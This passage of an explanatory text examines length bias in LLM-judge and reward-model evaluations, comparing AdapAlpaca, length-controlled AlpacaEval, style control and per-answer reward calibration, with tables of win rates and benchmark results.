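Another approach is to compare answers of about equal length, which avoids using a regression to estimate the result at equal length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this with a benchmark called AdapAlpaca. GPT-4 answered each AlpacaEval question five times, once in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the GPT-4 answer from the same band.

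They base the method on a theory of why longer answers win. In their account, an answer's quality is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and they assume it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the answer's conditional entropy, roughly how much information it adds beyond what the question determines, and it grows with length.

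Some of their tests support the idea that judges favor information rather than length itself. Pasting the same answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers with broad, unrelated detail also lost to ordinary ones, while detailed answers that stayed on topic won. But entropy doesn't measure whether information is true or whether a step is necessary. The assumption about desirability is also doubtful for reasoning, since an answer that must show a long derivation can't be both complete and short.

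Hu and colleagues then asked human judges and the GPT-4 judge to compare answers that GPT-4 had written under three prompts. The third prompt asked for answers that were relevant and logical as well as detailed. The table gives win rates as percentages.

| Prompt | AlpacaEval, people | AlpacaEval, judge | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AdapAlpaca, people | AdapAlpaca, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
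| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

They conclude from the first three columns that length control is unreliable, because the controlled figures differ from the human ones by up to 24 points. The comparison is unfair because people voted on answers of different lengths, whereas the controlled score estimates what the result would be if the lengths were equal.

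The human votes on AdapAlpaca are a fairer comparison for the controlled score because lengths there were similar. The gaps are then about six points for concise answers and two for detailed ones, but for the third prompt the controlled score is 9.5 points too low. That prompt asked for answers that were both better and longer, a case where a regression would be expected to remove credit for real quality. This is only one prompt and one model, but it is the most direct evidence here that this happens in practice.

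Matching the reference's length to the answer's has its own faults. The length bands are wide enough that a 20-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same one. Asking GPT-4 for 600 words on a simple question may also produce a padded reference that is easy to beat. In one example, a model wrote more than 500 words on whether a tweet was offensive. People preferred the much shorter reference from AlpacaEval, while the GPT-4 judge preferred the long answer. With a reference from AdapAlpaca, people and the judge agreed. But because that reference is about as long as the answer, the comparison can't penalize the model for needless length. The AdapAlpaca paper acknowledges that stretching or shrinking a reference can change its quality.

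The AdapAlpaca study tested the effect of DPO, which tends to lengthen answers, on three sizes of the Tülu 2 model. Answers grew by roughly 80 words after DPO. On AlpacaEval, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points from the smallest model to the largest. On AdapAlpaca, where the judge compares answers of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained after controlling for length, though some of it may still be a change of style.

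### Correcting rewards one answer at a time

The leaderboard regressions correct a model's overall score. The calibration method of Huang and colleagues corrects the reward for each answer, so developers can use it in training. To find the typical reward at a given length, it takes the answers closest to that length, gives the nearest ones the most weight and fits a straight line through their rewards. It repeats the fit several times, with less weight on outliers. If $\hat r(L)$ is the resulting estimate for length $L$, the corrected difference between two answers is

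$$\big(r_1 - r_2\big) - \big(\hat r(L_1) - \hat r(L_2)\big).$$

Suppose a long answer has a reward of 4.0 and a short one 3.5, but answers of those lengths typically get 3.8 and 3.0. The long answer leads by 0.5, while length alone predicts a lead of 0.8. The corrected difference is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the short answer ranks higher.

Across 33 reward models, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A simpler correction that subtracts a fixed amount per character reduced it only to 0.21 and left some models preferring short answers. Applying the calibration to counts of headers, lists and bold text instead of length raised the reward models' accuracy by an average of 1.86 percentage points, less than correcting for length did.

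When good answers really are longer, calibration has the same fault as length control. It can also overcorrect badly, as it did with FsfairX on the easy pairs of RM-Bench.

### What the corrected scores estimate

The methods answer different questions, and none of the questions is about reasoning.

| Method | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | How often an AI judge would prefer the model to a fixed baseline if their answers were equally long |
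| Arena style control | How strong a model would be among voters if both answers had the same length and Markdown |
| SEAL Showdown | The same, with equal loading times as well |
| AdapAlpaca | How often a judge prefers the model's answer to a GPT-4 answer in the same length band |
| Reward calibration | How far an answer's reward exceeds what is typical for its length |

Each correction starts from a judge's preference and subtracts part of it, so the result can only reflect what the judge noticed. Two answers to the boiler question might have the same length and layout, but one puts the repair at £7,000 and the other at £8,000. If the judge doesn't check the sum, both get the same score, and a correction can't separate them because they don't differ in form. A vote also can't show whether the total came from a calculation or a guess. Testing that requires a question with a known answer,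 preferably one that changes when a fact such as the length of the lease changes.

Preferences have been a poor guide on tasks with checkable answers. Feuer and colleagues found that AI judges' preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of world knowledge, safety and instruction following. Controlling for length doesn't necessarily help. When Huang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with DPO on uncorrected rewards, its length-controlled win rate rose from 47.0% to 62.8% in one set-up. Its average on eight benchmarks, including GSM8K and GPQA, fell from 63.7% to 58.9% with one reward model and to 55.3% with another, a loss that the win rate alone would not have revealed. Calibrated rewards raised the win rate by about seven more points and reduced the benchmark loss, but didn't eliminate it. The researchers suspect that a high learning rate caused some of the loss.
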